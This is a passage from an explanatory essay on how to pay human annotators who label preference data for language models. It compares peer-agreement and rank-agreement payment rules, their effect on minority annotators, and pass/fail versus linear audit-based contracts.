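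The second test used Last.fm, a music site where users list friends. Users earned points if they matched a friend on whether they listened to a given artist, and lost points if they matched someone who wasn't a friend. For Lady Gaga, users earned 0.37 points on average, and 76% had a positive score. For the Beatles, the average was 0.137, and 68.5% had a positive score. These results support rewarding a match with someone likely to agree and deducting for a match with someone less likely to, but they aren't evidence about preference labels, because the test involved no comparisons.

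### Paying for agreement between rankings

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks annotators for more than one comparison. An annotator can rank all the responses, rank an assigned subset, name the best few, or sort the responses into tiers of fixed sizes. Two annotators each earn a point for every pair of responses they order the same way and lose a point for every pair they order oppositely. Five responses form ten pairs, so if two annotators' rankings differ on two pairs, each annotator earns 8 − 2 = 6 points.

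This is again payment for agreement, which with only two responses means payment for a match. It works in theory because the model assumes that all annotators see noisy versions of one true order and, before reading, have no reason to expect any response to do better than another. Maya's preference for A over B is then her best evidence about what her colleagues think, so she is most likely to agree with them if she reports it honestly. The model allows some annotators to be much noisier than others.

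The guarantee is stronger than one about average pay. If the other annotators are honest, an annotator who ranks honestly is at least as likely to reach any given level of pay as with any other ranking. Honesty is therefore also best for annotators who dislike risk, or who care only about earning enough for the project to hire them again. The proof turns a false ranking into the honest one by swapping neighbouring responses that are in the wrong order. Each swap changes one comparison and improves the annotator's chances.

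The rule needs more overlap between annotators than the bonus-penalty payment does. For every pair that an annotator ranks, there must be some chance that the colleague who determines the score has ranked it too. When annotators rank different subsets, the project should also score each of them against one random colleague instead of adding up the scores against all colleagues. Suppose the project adds up the scores, and Maya thinks the correct order of three responses is 1, 2, 3. One accurate colleague has compared 1 with 2, another accurate colleague has compared 1 with 3, and a third has compared 2 with 3 almost at random. If Maya is very cautious, she might prefer to lie and swap 1 and 2 in her report, because she would then be less likely to disagree with both accurate colleagues and receive the lowest total.

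In simulations with 25 annotators and 30 items, honest rankings earned more than random ones at every level of pay. In samples of 25 real sushi rankings, this held over most of the pay range but not all of it. Randomly swapping neighbouring items in one person's sushi ranking lowered that person's average pay, and more swaps lowered it further.

The simulations also measured how sharply pay falls, relative to its random variation, when one annotator becomes noisier. With many items, rank agreement did better than every alternative, including the bonus-penalty payment. But this test treated pairs as independent tasks, so it is weak evidence about the version of the bonus-penalty payment that uses linked comparisons.

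Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling the responses and rephrasing them for each annotator, to stop annotators from coordinating on something other than quality. Shuffling is harmless, but rephrasing changes what annotators are judging, since they may rightly prefer one wording to another. Annotators could also still coordinate on length, unless the project deliberately changes it when rephrasing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well when there are cues other than quality to coordinate on.

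### What a minority annotator earns

Both payment rules assume that everyone's judgements reflect the same underlying order. We can test them on the two camps from earlier, where 80% of annotators prefer shorter answers and 20% prefer more thorough ones. For simplicity, we suppose everyone follows their own taste without error and the project draws colleagues at random from a large pool.

| Average payment | Honest majority | Honest minority | Minority that answers like the majority |
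|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus-penalty, per comparison | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rank agreement, per ranking of five | 6 | −6 | 6 |

Annotators who know they are in the minority earn the most by pretending to share the majority's taste. If the two groups disagree on only 30% of prompts, an honest minority annotator earns 0.35 per comparison under the bonus-penalty rule, while everyone else earns 0.59.

Annotators who don't know which camp they belong to have no such incentive, because their own preference is still evidence that they are in the larger one. But they could learn which camp they are in from their pay, especially if the project reports pay for each prompt.

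In the 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues concede the problem with the example of a person who likes new technology but whose payment depends on two people who care about price and ease of use. They consider the assumption reasonable for the quality of language models' responses, where they expect wide agreement. It probably holds for many prompts, but it fails on contested ones. The damage there is also harder to repair than when a detection score wrongly flags dissenters, because a project can restore labels it has filtered out but can't recover preferences that annotators never reported.

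Scoring people against colleagues with similar tastes, as the Last.fm test did with friends, would remove the penalty, but the project would have to know which people have similar tastes before it pays anyone.

### A pass mark or a sliding scale

Paying for audit results avoids some of these problems, because repeating a pair checks an annotator's label against their own earlier one. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues ask how a company should turn an audit score into pay. In their model, the company offers a contract, and the annotator then chooses a level of diligence η between 0 and 1, where higher η takes more effort. The company sees only the audit score. Liu and colleagues compare its outcome with what it could achieve if it observed η directly.

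They compare two contracts. A pass/fail contract pays a bonus if the score reaches a set mark, and a linear contract pays in proportion to the score. With n audited labels, the company's shortfall from the benchmark shrinks in proportion to

1/√(I n log n) for pass/fail pay, and 1/(I n) for linear pay,

where I, the Fisher information, measures how much one audited label reveals about diligence. No contract of any kind can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than linear pay. For a company that starts with 100 audited labels, cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes 1,000 labels with linear pay and about 5,400 with pass/fail pay. These rates describe large audits. They leave out constants, so they don't prove that linear pay is better for every small one.

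To see how the incentives differ, suppose the project shows annotators 100 pairs a second time, and a fully careful annotator matches their earlier answer 95% of the time. One contract pays $100 for at least 90 matches. Under the other, pay rises linearly from $0 at 50 matches to $100 at 95, and the same rate applies below 50 and above 95.

| Diligence | Average pass/fail pay | Average linear pay |
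|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | under $1 | $60 |
| 0.8 | $16 | $80 |
| 0.9 | $65 | $90 |
| 1 | $99 | $100 |

Under pass/fail pay, an annotator gains almost nothing by raising their diligence from 0 to 0.6, so someone who finds high diligence too tiring has little reason not to click at random. An annotator with a diligence of 0.9 has a 35% chance of receiving no bonus, whereas linear pay would typically vary by about $7. More audits don't fix the incentives for annotators who are already diligent. With 1,000 repeats and a pass mark of 900, an annotator with a diligence of 0.93 earns the bonus 99% of the time and has little reason to improve.

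Frick and colleagues (2023) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, that pass/fail pay is the best contract and its shortfall shrinks exponentially. They assumed that people choose among a few separate levels of effort, so a pass mark set between "careful" and "careless" soon separates the two. But annotators can cut their effort by amounts too small for the audit to detect, so a model with continuous effort seems closer to labelling work.

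Both formulas depend on I times n, so a manager can improve the contract by making the audit more informative or larger. For an annotator with a diligence of 0.8, 100 repeats with δ = 0.1 carry as much information as about 6,500 expert checks on pairs where careful people and the expert both split 70 to 30. If δ is 0.64, as the small human sample suggested, the 100 repeats carry only as much information as about 540 of those checks.

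The model lets annotators choose only how often to be careful, so it leaves out those who follow a fixed rule instead of judging the responses. Someone who always picks the longer response gives matching labels on all 100 repeats and would earn $111 under the linear contract, $11 more than a fully careful annotator. A manager who pays for consistency should therefore also base part of the pay on gold questions where the longer response is worse.
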